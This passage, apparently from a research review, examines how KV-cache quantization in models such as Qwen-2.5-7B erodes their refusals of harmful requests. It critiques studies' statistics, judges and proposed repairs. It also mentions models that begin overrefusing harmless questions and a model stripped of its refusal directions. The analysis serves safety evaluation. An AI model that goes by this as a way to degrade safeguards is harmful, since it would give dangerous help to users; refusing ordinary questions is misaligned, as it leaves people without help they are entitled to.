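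WildGuard's labels for this model are also hard to interpret. With a 4-bit cache, WildGuard labelled as refusals 10% of Qwen-2.5-7B's answers to the harmful requests in AdvBench and 97% of its answers to the harmless questions in XSTest. A working model is unlikely to behave this way. More likely, many answers were unusable and WildGuard labelled them differently depending on the question.

The human labellers were told to count garbled text as a refusal unless it fulfilled the request, and to count an answer as compliance only if it contained harmful help that someone could act on. By their labels, the 4-bit Qwen lost 90.5% of its refusals, almost the same as the 90.3% measured with WildGuard. This is the best evidence that the answers were harmful. But the 200 labelled answers came from four models and included both 16-bit and low-bit versions, leaving roughly 25 requests per model. The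 same comparison lists a loss of 1.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, which no sample of 25 could produce, and the paper doesn't explain the calculation.

Llama-3.1-8B lost 18 refusals when Xu and colleagues rounded only its keys to 3 bits, but 8 when they rounded its values too. In another appendix, they took 16 requests that the model stopped refusing only in the first case, and used the unquantized model to measure the perplexity of both answers. With only the keys rounded, the answers were fluent, averaging 1,137 characters and a perplexity of 2.7. With both rounded, the answers were garbled, averaging 76 characters and a perplexity of 15.2, and WildGuard counted them as refusals.

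Broken text can therefore lower the count of lost refusals as well as raise it. The fluent Llama answers suggest that a model with a damaged cache can, at least occasionally, give readable help with harmful requests. Xu and colleagues report no such test for the 465 Qwen answers behind their most striking number.

### Refusal directions and stretched grids

The proposed explanation builds on earlier research, which found that a few directions in a model's activations (fixed weighted combinations of channels) largely determine whether it refuses. If the channels that carry the refusal signal have a narrow range but share a scale with an outlier channel, the outlier widens the gaps between levels, as the 12.0 did in the earlier rounding example, and rounding removes most of the signal. Perplexity might not change much, because it depends on all the channels.

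Xu and colleagues turn this into a formula. Rounding with a step of Δ gives an average squared error of about Δ²/12. If all channels share one scale, Δ = R / (2^b − 1), where R is the widest channel's range. If each channel has its own scale, channel c's own range R_c replaces R. The number of bits cancels when one error is divided by the other. For a set S of channels that matter for refusals, the share of the error that separate scales would remove is

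PCR = 1 − mean(R_S²) / R²

PCR stands for per-channel reduction, and R_S for the ranges of the channels in S. Suppose the widest channel has a range of 12 and two refusal channels have ranges of 1 and 2. The mean of their squares is 2.5, so PCR = 1 − 2.5/144 = 0.98, and separate scales would remove 98% of the error. The paper calls this case "outlier-crushes-safety". If the refusal channels had ranges of 11 and 12, they would be outliers themselves, so PCR would be only 0.08, a case called "outlier-as-safety".

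The derivation assumes that errors spread evenly within each step. That fails when a channel's whole range is smaller than one step, and in the first example the step at 3 bits would be 1.7. The larger gap is that the paper reports no ranges for the refusal channels, so readers cannot compare the formula with data. What Xu and colleagues measured is a different quantity with the same name:

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with one scale per channel) / (refusals lost with one shared scale)

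Qwen-2.5-7B lost 33 of 48 refusals on the custom prompts when its first layer used a shared 3-bit scale, and 15 when it used separate scales. Separate scales therefore reduced the losses by 55%, which is the PCR. The two versions should be related if larger errors always cause more lost refusals, but that is another assumption.

Xu and colleagues say in their abstract that the refusal directions are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the full set of activations, but they did not measure this factor. They derived it by assuming that the refusal signal has only 0.1% to 1% of the average strength per dimension, a range they chose because it would fit the gap between refusals and perplexity. Their proof also shows that having few dimensions does not by itself make a signal fragile.

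They did measure how much of the rounding error lies along a refusal direction, which they estimated from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. This error was 7.50 in Qwen-2.5-7B's most sensitive layer and 0.91 in Mistral-7B's, a ratio of 8.2. Most of that difference comes from Qwen's larger total error, which was 131.7 against Mistral's 29.2. The error along the refusal direction was 5.7% of the total for Qwen and 3.1% for Mistral.

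A further experiment rounded only some channels of Qwen's first layer to 3 bits. Rounding the outliers (the top 5% of channels by magnitude) eliminated 16% of AdvBench refusals, and rounding all the others eliminated 75%. Rounding only the half of the channels with the smallest magnitudes eliminated none. The paper doesn't specify whether the grid still had to cover the outliers in these tests. If it did, the coarse grid erased the smaller half of the channels without affecting refusals, which would be surprising under the proposed explanation. If it didn't, the experiment did not reproduce the way outliers stretch the grid.

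To explain the sudden collapses, Xu and colleagues model a refusal as a score with a margin m above a threshold. Random errors with a standard deviation of σ then flip it with probability

Φ(−m / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing one bit roughly doubles σ. If m is 4σ at 4 bits, the probability is 0.003% there, about 2% at 3 bits and 16% at 2 bits. This does give a sharp rise, but the probability can never exceed 50%, since random errors are as likely to strengthen a refusal as to weaken it. Losses of 80% to 98% need something that pushes most answers the same way, such as a general breakdown of the model.

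### The layer scan

To find where the damage starts, Xu and colleagues rounded one layer at a time to 3 bits and kept the rest at 16 bits. They used one shared scale for the whole layer, which is harsher than the per-token scales in the main tests.

| Model | Most sensitive layer, counting from 0 | Refusals lost from that layer alone | Layers that cost more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 68.8% | 8 of 28 |
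| Mistral-7B | 3 | 34.2% | 12 of 32 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 31 | 23.5% | 33 of 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 19.6% | 3 of 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 5.4% | 0 of 42 |

These results come from the 63 custom prompts. On AdvBench, layer 0 of Qwen-2.5-7B again had the largest loss, 82.9%, and only one other layer, the last, had a loss above 10%. The last layer's loss was 56.3% with the shared scale but zero with per-token scales, so the scan can find weaknesses that are absent in a milder format.

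Rounding the keys caused nearly all of Qwen's lost refusals. Rounding only the keys to 4 bits eliminated 92.2% of its refusals, while rounding only the values eliminated 0.6%. All 465 flipped answers differed from the originals at the first token, while most of Mistral-7B's flipped answers diverged between the second and tenth tokens.

Xu and colleagues interpret the scan as showing where refusals are located in each model. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a simpler explanation is that low-bit rounding in layer 0 seems to break the whole model, including its refusals. The large constant in the model's keys, described earlier, dominates this layer. Zhang found that, with an FP8 cache, keeping only layer 0 in 16 bits raised the model's score on a set of mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with refusals, from 1.5% to 72.0%. *KVTuner* (2025) also found that the pattern of attention errors across the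 model's layers was the same for mathematics questions and ordinary conversations.

*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a second paper on the same experiments, attributes the differences between models to how their makers trained them to refuse, not to their architecture. No experiment separates the effects of training from those of architecture. The constant in Qwen's keys is a feature of the architecture. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 lost 0.2% of its refusals at 4 bits, while the 7-billion-parameter version lost 90.3%.

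Rounding more layers sometimes removed fewer refusals. Mistral-7B lost 81.6% of its refusals with its first four layers rounded, but 60.5% with all 32 rounded. Yi-1.5-9B lost 91.2% with its first 13 layers rounded and 70.6% with all 48. One possible reason is that the more heavily damaged models produced more garbled text, which WildGuard counted as refusals.

### From diagnosis to repair

The proposed procedure has four steps and takes about 35 minutes on one GPU:

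1. Round each layer alone and find the one that costs the most refusals.
2. Count how many layers cost more than 10% and more than 20%.
3. Measure PCR in the most sensitive layer, normally with 20 prompts.
4. Choose a repair. A high PCR suggests giving every 64 channels their own scale, and a low one suggests keeping the most sensitive layers in 16 bits. Models in between, or with many sensitive layers, may need both.

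The table shows the results on AdvBench.

| Model | Bits | Repair | Refusals lost before | Refusals lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | Layers 0–1 in 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | Groups of 64 | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | Groups of 64 | 46.2% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | Groups of 64 | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | Layers 0–14 in 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% |
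| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | Groups of 64 | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | Groups of 64 | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | Groups of 64 | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | Groups of 64 | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The improvements in the first five rows are too large to be due to chance. For Mistral-7B, the repair reduced lost refusals from 50 to 24, and no choice of layers to keep at 16 bits gave a statistically significant improvement. Llama-3.1-8B went from four lost refusals to one, so the repair was hardly tested. The paper doesn't try the repair at 2 bits, where the model lost 58% of its refusals. On the custom prompts with the harsher 3-bit rounding, groups of 64 increased Llama's lost refusals by 46%.

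Keeping more layers in 16 bits can sometimes lose more refusals. Qwen-2.5-7B lost only 3 AdvBench refusals with three layers in 16 bits, but it lost 30 when a fourth was added. Xu and colleagues suspect that the switch from exact to rounded layers causes extra damage at certain points, and they recommend trying several settings.

PCR is often calculated from very few refusals. Mistral-7B's 77% comes from 13 lost refusals with the shared scale and 3 with separate ones, and Gemma-2-9B's 100% comes from 3 and 0. When Xu and colleagues drew random sets of 20 AdvBench prompts, the middle 90% of estimates for Mistral ran from 0% to 100%. With all of AdvBench, Qwen-2.5-7B's PCR was 74% instead of 55%. At that PCR, and with only two of its layers causing losses above 20%, the procedure's rules would prescribe groups of 64 alone, which left Qwen's losses at 88.2%. No model had a PCR below 30%, the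 range meant for "outlier-as-safety", so that category has no clear example.

A test on OLMo-2-7B, a model outside the original group, went better. Its PCR was 100%, and quantizing in groups of 64 reduced its lost refusals on 200 AdvBench requests from 58% to zero.

The repairs also use more memory than the paper lists. For Qwen-2.5-7B it lists 7%, which is the share of layers kept in 16 bits (2 of 28). Each of these layers takes four times as much space as a 4-bit one, so the cache grows by 21%. For Phi-3.5-mini the paper lists 47%, but a cache with 15 layers in 16 bits and 17 in 3 bits averages 9.1 bits per number, three times the size of the 3-bit cache. An ordinary 8-bit cache would be smaller, and Phi would lose only 0.6% of its refusals. The paper lists 3% for groups of 64, but they add about half a bit per number, or a quarter of the size of a 2-bit cache.

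Xu and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests. With it, Mistral-7B lost only 0.6% of its refusals at 4 bits, compared with 7.3% after the recommended repair. The prompt helped nearly every model at 3 and 4 bits, though Qwen-2.5-7B still lost 80% of its refusals at 4 bits. At 2 bits, it increased losses in four of the nine models tested, including Llama-3.1-8B, where they rose from 58% to 74%.

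### Simple rounding and deployed caches

Xu and colleagues describe their per-token rounding as equivalent to the rounding in Hugging Face's software and vLLM. Their rounding is coarser than most 4-bit formats in use, because all of a token's keys in a layer share one scale. KIVI avoids this with per-channel key scales, so the team also tested KIVI's way of grouping numbers.

| Model | Bits | Simple rounding | KIVI's grouping | Hadamard rotation |
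|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | 13.8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2 | 80.2% | 62.1% | 92.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 80.2% | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58.1% | 17.6% | 42.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

With KIVI's grouping, no model lost more refusals than with simple rounding, and the largest loss at 4 bits fell from 90.3% to 13.8%. Most models still did poorly at 2 bits. DeepSeek-7B lost 66% of its refusals there, although per-channel scales had seemed likely to help it a lot given its PCR of 88%. The paper counts the KIVI results as a success for the diagnostic because the diagnostic predicted the direction of the change for all eight models tested, but every model with refusals to recover improved, whatever its PCR.

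For Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits, KIVI's grouping preserved far more refusals than simple rounding, even though its reconstruction error was higher (0.78 against 0.59). Simple rounding broke the model, but someone choosing between the two by mean squared error would have picked it.

The complete KIVI method should do better on these prompts than the table suggests, because the paper describes only KIVI's grouping, not its exact prefill or its buffer of unrounded recent tokens. Most of the test requests are about a sentence long. KIVI would round none of their keys until the conversation reached 128 tokens, and by then the model would usually have refused or begun to help. A long conversation before the harmful request would remove much of this protection. Xu and colleagues put up to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text before the requests, and the losses did not consistently increase, but they used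 simple rounding, which affects short prompts too.

At 2 bits, rotation removed Gemma-2-9B's refusal losses but increased Qwen-2.5-7B's from 80% to 92%. The paper takes the increase as a sign that Qwen's refusals depend on its outlier channels. But Qwen's perplexity was already about 53,000 with simple 2-bit rounding, and in a model that damaged, the increase may reflect only how WildGuard labels its output.

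vLLM has since added other 4-bit formats. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running AI models cheaply, compares three of them, TurboQuant, NVFP4 and one called int4_per_token_head. The last is the closest to the paper's simple rounding, but its name implies a separate scale for each attention head, so an outlier in one head would not stretch the grid for the others. Xu and colleagues tested none of the three, though they did measure refusals with vLLM's FP8 caches.

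## Does an 8-bit cache weaken safety? Two measurements that disagree

Xu and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B, running in vLLM, lost 30.3% of its refusals with an FP8 cache in the E5M2 format and 7.1% with E4M3. In the self-published *Technical Report 145*, Kadadekar (2026) tested E4M3 on three smaller models and found no statistically significant effect on safety. The disagreement matters because 8-bit caches are already common, but most of it disappears when one compares the two studies on the same benchmark, format and model family.

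### Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM

Xu and colleagues ran this test on only one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. They served it with vLLM 0.13.0 on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and gave it 100 harmful requests from AdvBench.

| Cache | Requests refused | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | 95% interval for the share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 99 | – | – | – |
| E4M3 | 93 | 7 | 1 | 3.5–13.9% |
| E5M2 | 69 | 30 | 0 | 22.1–40.0% |

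The numbers of refusals gained were calculated from the totals. With E5M2, all 30 changes were towards compliance, which is far too one-sided to be chance. With E4M3, the split was seven to one, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

Xu and colleagues compare these losses with a 0.2% loss for simulated 8-bit rounding with evenly spaced levels. The 0.2% is one lost refusal out of 515, measured on all 520 AdvBench requests. In a conference summary, they describe the E5M2 loss as roughly 150 times worse, but that ratio is very imprecise because it depends on a single refusal. On HarmBench, the same simulated cache lost 7 of the model's 200 refusals (3.5%) and gained 8.

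They attribute the FP8 losses to the small number of fraction bits. This is plausible for a model whose keys contain a large constant. Suppose a key channel holds 11.6, 12.0 and 12.3 for three tokens. Between 8 and 16, E4M3 has levels 1 apart and E5M2 has levels 2 apart, so both formats round all three to 12. An evenly spaced 8-bit grid from −0.5 to 12.3 has steps of 0.05, so it keeps them distinct.

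A smaller test on an AMD GPU gave a result in the same direction. Xu and colleagues stored the cache in real 8-bit formats and tested Qwen-2.5-7B on 19 harmful requests that it had refused at 16 bits. The model answered three of them when the cache used E4M3 and one when it used 8-bit integers.

### Three small models with and without FP8

Kadadekar tested Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B with vLLM 0.19.1 on a laptop with an RTX 4080. The weights stayed at 16-bit precision, the models always picked the most probable token, and only the cache setting changed.

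Each model received 518 safety prompts. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and a set of many-shot attacks, which put many examples of unsafe behavior in the prompt. Other prompts came from BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about social groups, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that many people answer with a popular misconception.

The table shows how many outcomes changed from safe to unsafe (first number) and from unsafe to safe (second number) with the FP8 cache.

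| Test | Prompts | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 100 | 1 / 5 | 3 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| JailbreakBench | 50 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 4 | 7 / 0 |
| Many-shot attacks | 120 | 3 / 1 | 6 / 2 | 15 / 17 |
| BBQ | 198 | 6 / 4 | 3 / 6 | 13 / 11 |
| TruthfulQA | 50 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 2 | 4 / 7 |
| All | 518 | 17 / 16 | 18 / 14 | 45 / 35 |

Kadadekar collected 24,054 answers, but the main safety comparison uses 3,108 of them, or 1,554 pairs. Another 18,036 come from tests of longer prompts, larger batches and five-turn conversations. Those tests covered only the two Llama models, not Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had by far the most changed outcomes.

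The extra tests showed no consistent harm. With 512 tokens of harmless text before the request, Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.4 points lower with FP8 than with the 16-bit cache, but with 1,024 tokens it scored 4.8 points higher. Batching up to eight requests did not measurably change the effect of FP8. At the end of 100 five-turn conversations, Llama-3.2-1B lost five safe outcomes and gained one, while none of Llama-3.2-3B's outcomes changed.

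### McNemar's test and the 145 changes

Kadadekar analysed the pairs with McNemar's test, which ignores every prompt whose outcome stayed the same. If the cache favours neither direction, each changed outcome is like a coin toss. With b changes towards unsafe answers and c towards safe ones, the test calculates

p = 2 × P(X ≥ max(b, c)),  where X counts heads in b + c fair tosses

and caps the result at 1. For Qwen's 45 and 35 changes, p is 0.31, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur 31% of the time by chance. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. When they run several tests, they apply a stricter threshold to some or all of them, because each additional test is another opportunity for a false alarm.

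Across the three models, 80 outcomes changed towards unsafe and 65 towards safe. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 24% of the time, so this is weak evidence of overall harm. The net change towards unsafe is 15 of 1,554 outcomes, or about one percentage point.

But 145 outcomes did change, about one in eleven. Like an unchanged accuracy score, a non-significant McNemar test can hide changes that cancel out.

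Some of the 145 changes may have causes other than rounding, since vLLM can use a different attention kernel when the cache is in FP8. Kadadekar did not run a second 16-bit baseline with the FP8 kernel to check this. Ordinary variation between identical runs was probably small. Kadadekar compared 36 baseline scores with those from earlier reports on the same models, and 34 matched exactly, although two runs can have the same score with different outcomes on individual prompts.

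### Why "not significant" is not "equivalent"

A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the test was too imprecise to find one. To tell these apart, Kadadekar ran equivalence tests, which require evidence that the difference is small. Kadadekar set a margin of ±3 percentage points and used two one-sided tests (TOST) to check whether the data ruled out both a loss and a gain at least that large. A model passes if the 90% confidence interval for its average change lies entirely within the margin.

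| Model | McNemar p | Change in average score, points | 90% interval | Equivalent within ±3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | −0.4 | −2.2 to +1.4 | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.60 | −0.6 | −2.4 to +1.2 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.31 | −3.1 | −5.9 to −0.3 | No |

The Llama intervals follow from the numbers of changed outcomes. They are evidence that FP8 has little net effect on the two Llama models' average across these five tests. McNemar's test gave no significant result for Qwen either, but Qwen's interval includes losses of almost 6 points, so there is no such evidence for that model.

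Qwen's average fell by 3.1 points, although 45 changes for the worse and 35 for the better would lower it by only 1.9. Partial credit on TruthfulQA answers may explain part of the difference, but the tables for individual tests do not fully account for it.

The equivalence margin is a choice about how much harm to accept. Of the 22 equivalence tests Kadadekar ran across the whole study, nine passed at ±3 points. At ±5 points, 17 would have passed, and at ±1 point, only two.

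Averaging over the five tests also hid the most worrying result, a drop in refusals of direct harmful requests. When the cache went from 16-bit to FP8, Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals fell from 98 to 92 of 100 on AdvBench and from 37 to 30 of 50 on JailbreakBench. All 13 changes on these two sets were from refusal to compliance. On the other 368 prompts, 32 outcomes became unsafe and 35 became safe, so including them in the average made the drop look smaller.

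Kadadekar considers the AdvBench changes too few to be significant by themselves. The six changes, all in one direction, give a p-value of 0.03, and JailbreakBench's seven, also all in one direction, give 0.016. With 15 combinations of model and test, one or two such results could occur by chance, and neither would remain significant after correcting for 15 tests. In *Technical Report — Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6*, Kadadekar later grouped the study with others as a "safety null line", a label that fits the Llama models better than Qwen.

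### The smallest effect the study could detect

Power is the probability that a test finds an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Kadadekar calculates that the study, with all three models pooled, had 80% power to detect a change of 4.5 points. That change is already larger than the 3-point margin, so the calculation does not support Kadadekar's claim that 518 prompts per model would reveal a loss of 3 points.

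The 4.5 points come from a formula for two separate groups of prompts. For a paired test, the number of changed outcomes matters more than the baseline score, and the smallest detectable net change is roughly

2.8 × √(b + c) / n

where n is the number of prompts. The factor 2.8 corresponds to 80% power at the usual 5% threshold. For Qwen this gives 2.8 × √80 / 518, or 4.8 points, and for each Llama model about 3.1 points. If FP8 really cost Qwen 3 points, a test of this size would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting it. Reaching 80% would take around 1,350 prompts, assuming that outcomes changed at the same rate.

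One hundred AdvBench requests are enough to reliably detect only larger effects. If a cache removes refusals and adds none, McNemar's test needs at least six changes to give a p below 0.05. A cache that removes 6% of refusals would produce that many in 100 requests only slightly more than half the time. Kadadekar gives a detectable effect of 3.4 points for the conversation test, based on 400 conversations, but that total combines two models and two cache formats, and each model had only 100 pairs.

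### How far the two studies disagree

The largest figure, 30.3%, is for E5M2, which Kadadekar did not test. On AdvBench with E4M3, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 7 of its 99 baseline refusals (7.1%) and gained one, while Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 6 of 98 (6.1%) and gained none. Together, that is 13 refusals lost and one gained. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. Combining the results is informal because the studies used different software and judges, but the combined result is stronger evidence than either alone.

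Much of the apparent contradiction comes from using different denominators. Six lost refusals are 6.1% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's AdvBench refusals but 1.2% of its 518 safety prompts. Xu and colleagues' tables mix up the two denominators, giving Mistral-7B's loss with a simulated 4-bit cache as 15.2% of both baseline refusals and all prompts. The second figure should be 9.6%, because the model lost 50 refusals on 520 prompts.

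Model family also seems to matter. On AdvBench and JailbreakBench together, the two Llama models had 7 changes towards compliance and 13 towards refusal. Qwen2.5-1.5B also got worse at tasks unrelated to safety. On 485 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, 70 of its answers went from right to wrong and 37 from wrong to right. The difference remained significant after correction (p = 0.0018). Its ARC-Challenge score fell from 74.0% to 61.5%, so ordinary accuracy tests would have shown a problem with this cache.

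*Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* reports that vLLM's FP8 cache did even worse general damage to Qwen2.5-7B, raising its perplexity from 6.27 to 231. The lost refusals therefore look like part of a broader failure in these models. A follow-up pilot, *Technical Report 152*, found that a Qwen model with an FP8 cache also leaned towards refusing harmless XSTest questions. That would match the pattern at lower bit widths, where models became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

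Model size explains less, since the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models had similar AdvBench losses. Larger Llama models might still behave differently from the two small ones in Kadadekar's study. A model's family also doesn't reliably predict how newer versions will behave. In *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache*, localbench tested the 8-bit and 4-bit caches in llama.cpp and found that Gemma was sensitive to cache quantization but Qwen was not.

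Scales are an unlikely explanation. Neither study describes calibrating them, so both probably used vLLM's default of 1.0. Rescaling helps when numbers exceed a format's maximum or are very close to zero. E5M2 covers a wider range than E4M3 at both ends, yet it lost more refusals, which suggests that the problem was low precision. The AMD test used a separate scale for every channel and still lost 3 of 19 refusals.

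The software is harder to rule out. The two studies used vLLM versions six minor releases apart, on different generations of GPU. Kadadekar states that FP8 caches need a newer generation than the RTX 3090, but Xu and colleagues ran one on that card, so vLLM may have used different code there. One version might also read the rounded cache during prefill while the other does not, in which case rounding could change the first word of a refusal only in the first. The summation fault that Kübler and colleagues repaired affects Hopper GPUs, and neither study used one.

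On a Hopper GPU, Qwen2.5-7B could solve almost no mathematics problems with an FP8 cache, whereas on the RTX 3090 it still refused 93 of 100 harmful requests. The setup might matter a lot, but the tasks also differ, and a model can perhaps produce a short refusal after it has lost the ability to calculate. Zhang did not test refusals on the Hopper system.

The two measurements also use different judges. Xu and colleagues used the WildGuard model to judge refusals, while Kadadekar's main results come from a program that searches answers for typical refusal phrases. Kadadekar compared the program with a second judge, the language model Gemma 3 12B, and the two agreed on 75% of safety answers. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.43. The kappa between WildGuard and human labels was 0.86.

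On AdvBench, Kadadekar's two judges disagreed on 29 of 300 answers, a larger share than the 6% of outcomes that changed for Qwen. A phrase search always gives identical text the same label, so it cannot produce a false change when the answer stayed the same. But it can count a reworded refusal as compliance, or miss harmful help that follows an apology. Kadadekar says that informal tests with the other judge's labels also found no significant difference, though the differences were slightly larger.

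### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A tester could run both Qwen models and two Llama models of similar sizes in both vLLM versions on the same GPU. Each combination would need one E4M3 run, one E5M2 run, and two 16-bit runs to measure ordinary variation. One of the 16-bit runs should use the same attention kernel as the FP8 runs, if vLLM allows it. Another E4M3 run with the first layer in 16 bits would test whether the large constant in Qwen's keys causes the losses.

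Running all 520 AdvBench requests would be enough to detect a 6% loss of refusals, which would be about 31 changed answers. Even a 2% loss would reach statistical significance about 95% of the time if no answers changed from compliance to refusal. XSTest's harmless questions would show whether the model had also begun to refuse too much. The same judge should label every answer, and people could read the few dozen whose labels changed.

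If Qwen loses refusals in both vLLM versions and Llama in neither, the model family is the likely cause. If the losses appear in only one version, the software is the likely cause. If they disappear when the first layer's cache stays in 16 bits, keeping it there is a fix that adds little memory.

### Bias, truthfulness and privacy

There is much less evidence on other kinds of trustworthiness. On BBQ, Kadadekar found 22 changes towards biased answers and 21 away from them, and no model's score moved by more than 1.5 points. The program and the second judge agreed on only 69% of these answers, so the test may miss real changes in bias. On TruthfulQA, 14 answers became less truthful and 11 became more truthful, but with 50 questions per model, the test could have detected only a large effect.

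*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) lists six earlier studies of quantization and trustworthiness. Only one, from 2024, included cache quantization. It used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and Adversarial GLUE, a set of language tasks with deliberately misleading wording.

Xu and colleagues tested privacy with 21 requests for private data, such as a named person's social security number. With simulated 8-bit caches, none of the ten models with published results lost more than one refusal. At 4 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 10 of its 15 refusals and Phi-3.5-mini lost 4 of 15. The models were not given the private data, so any answer would usually be made up. The test measures whether a model is willing to answer, not whether it reveals secrets from a document in its prompt.

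The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for a more complete FP8 setup. The model, Beam, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in BF16 and 89.7% with both weights and cache in FP8. It complied with 81.5% and 81.6% of harmless ones. The averages are reassuring, but the test changed weights and cache together and sampled answers at random, and the report gives only totals, which can hide lost refusals.

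The studies of toxic language, stereotypes in freely written text and human-rated safety in Kharinaev and colleagues' overview quantize weights, and in some cases activations, but not the cache. Their results cannot replace cache tests, because the error in a quantized cache depends on the text the model is reading.

### What studies of quantized weights found

Studies of weight quantization disagree too. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 11 versions of six models, with weights reduced to 4 bits by two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points in seven of the 11 versions, while measures of text quality stayed stable or improved. An 8-bit format changed refusal rates by at most 2.6 points. But Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found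 that 4-bit weights left the success rate of harmful requests unchanged or lower in seven of nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. In a study by Kharinaev and colleagues, human raters judged 7.4% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsafe at 16 bits, 7.8% with one 4-bit method and 13.5% with a 2-bit method.

In *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits and measured safety with SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 62.6 to between 51.6 and 57.5 with four established methods that adjust the numbers before rounding. It fell to 60.1 with a method designed to preserve the model's safety training.

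However, SafetyBench measures knowledge about safety, so it can miss a large change in behavior. Kharinaev and colleagues also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which other developers had removed the refusal directions. It scored 73.9 on SafetyBench, the same as the original, but people judged 37% of its answers unsafe, compared with 7% for the original.
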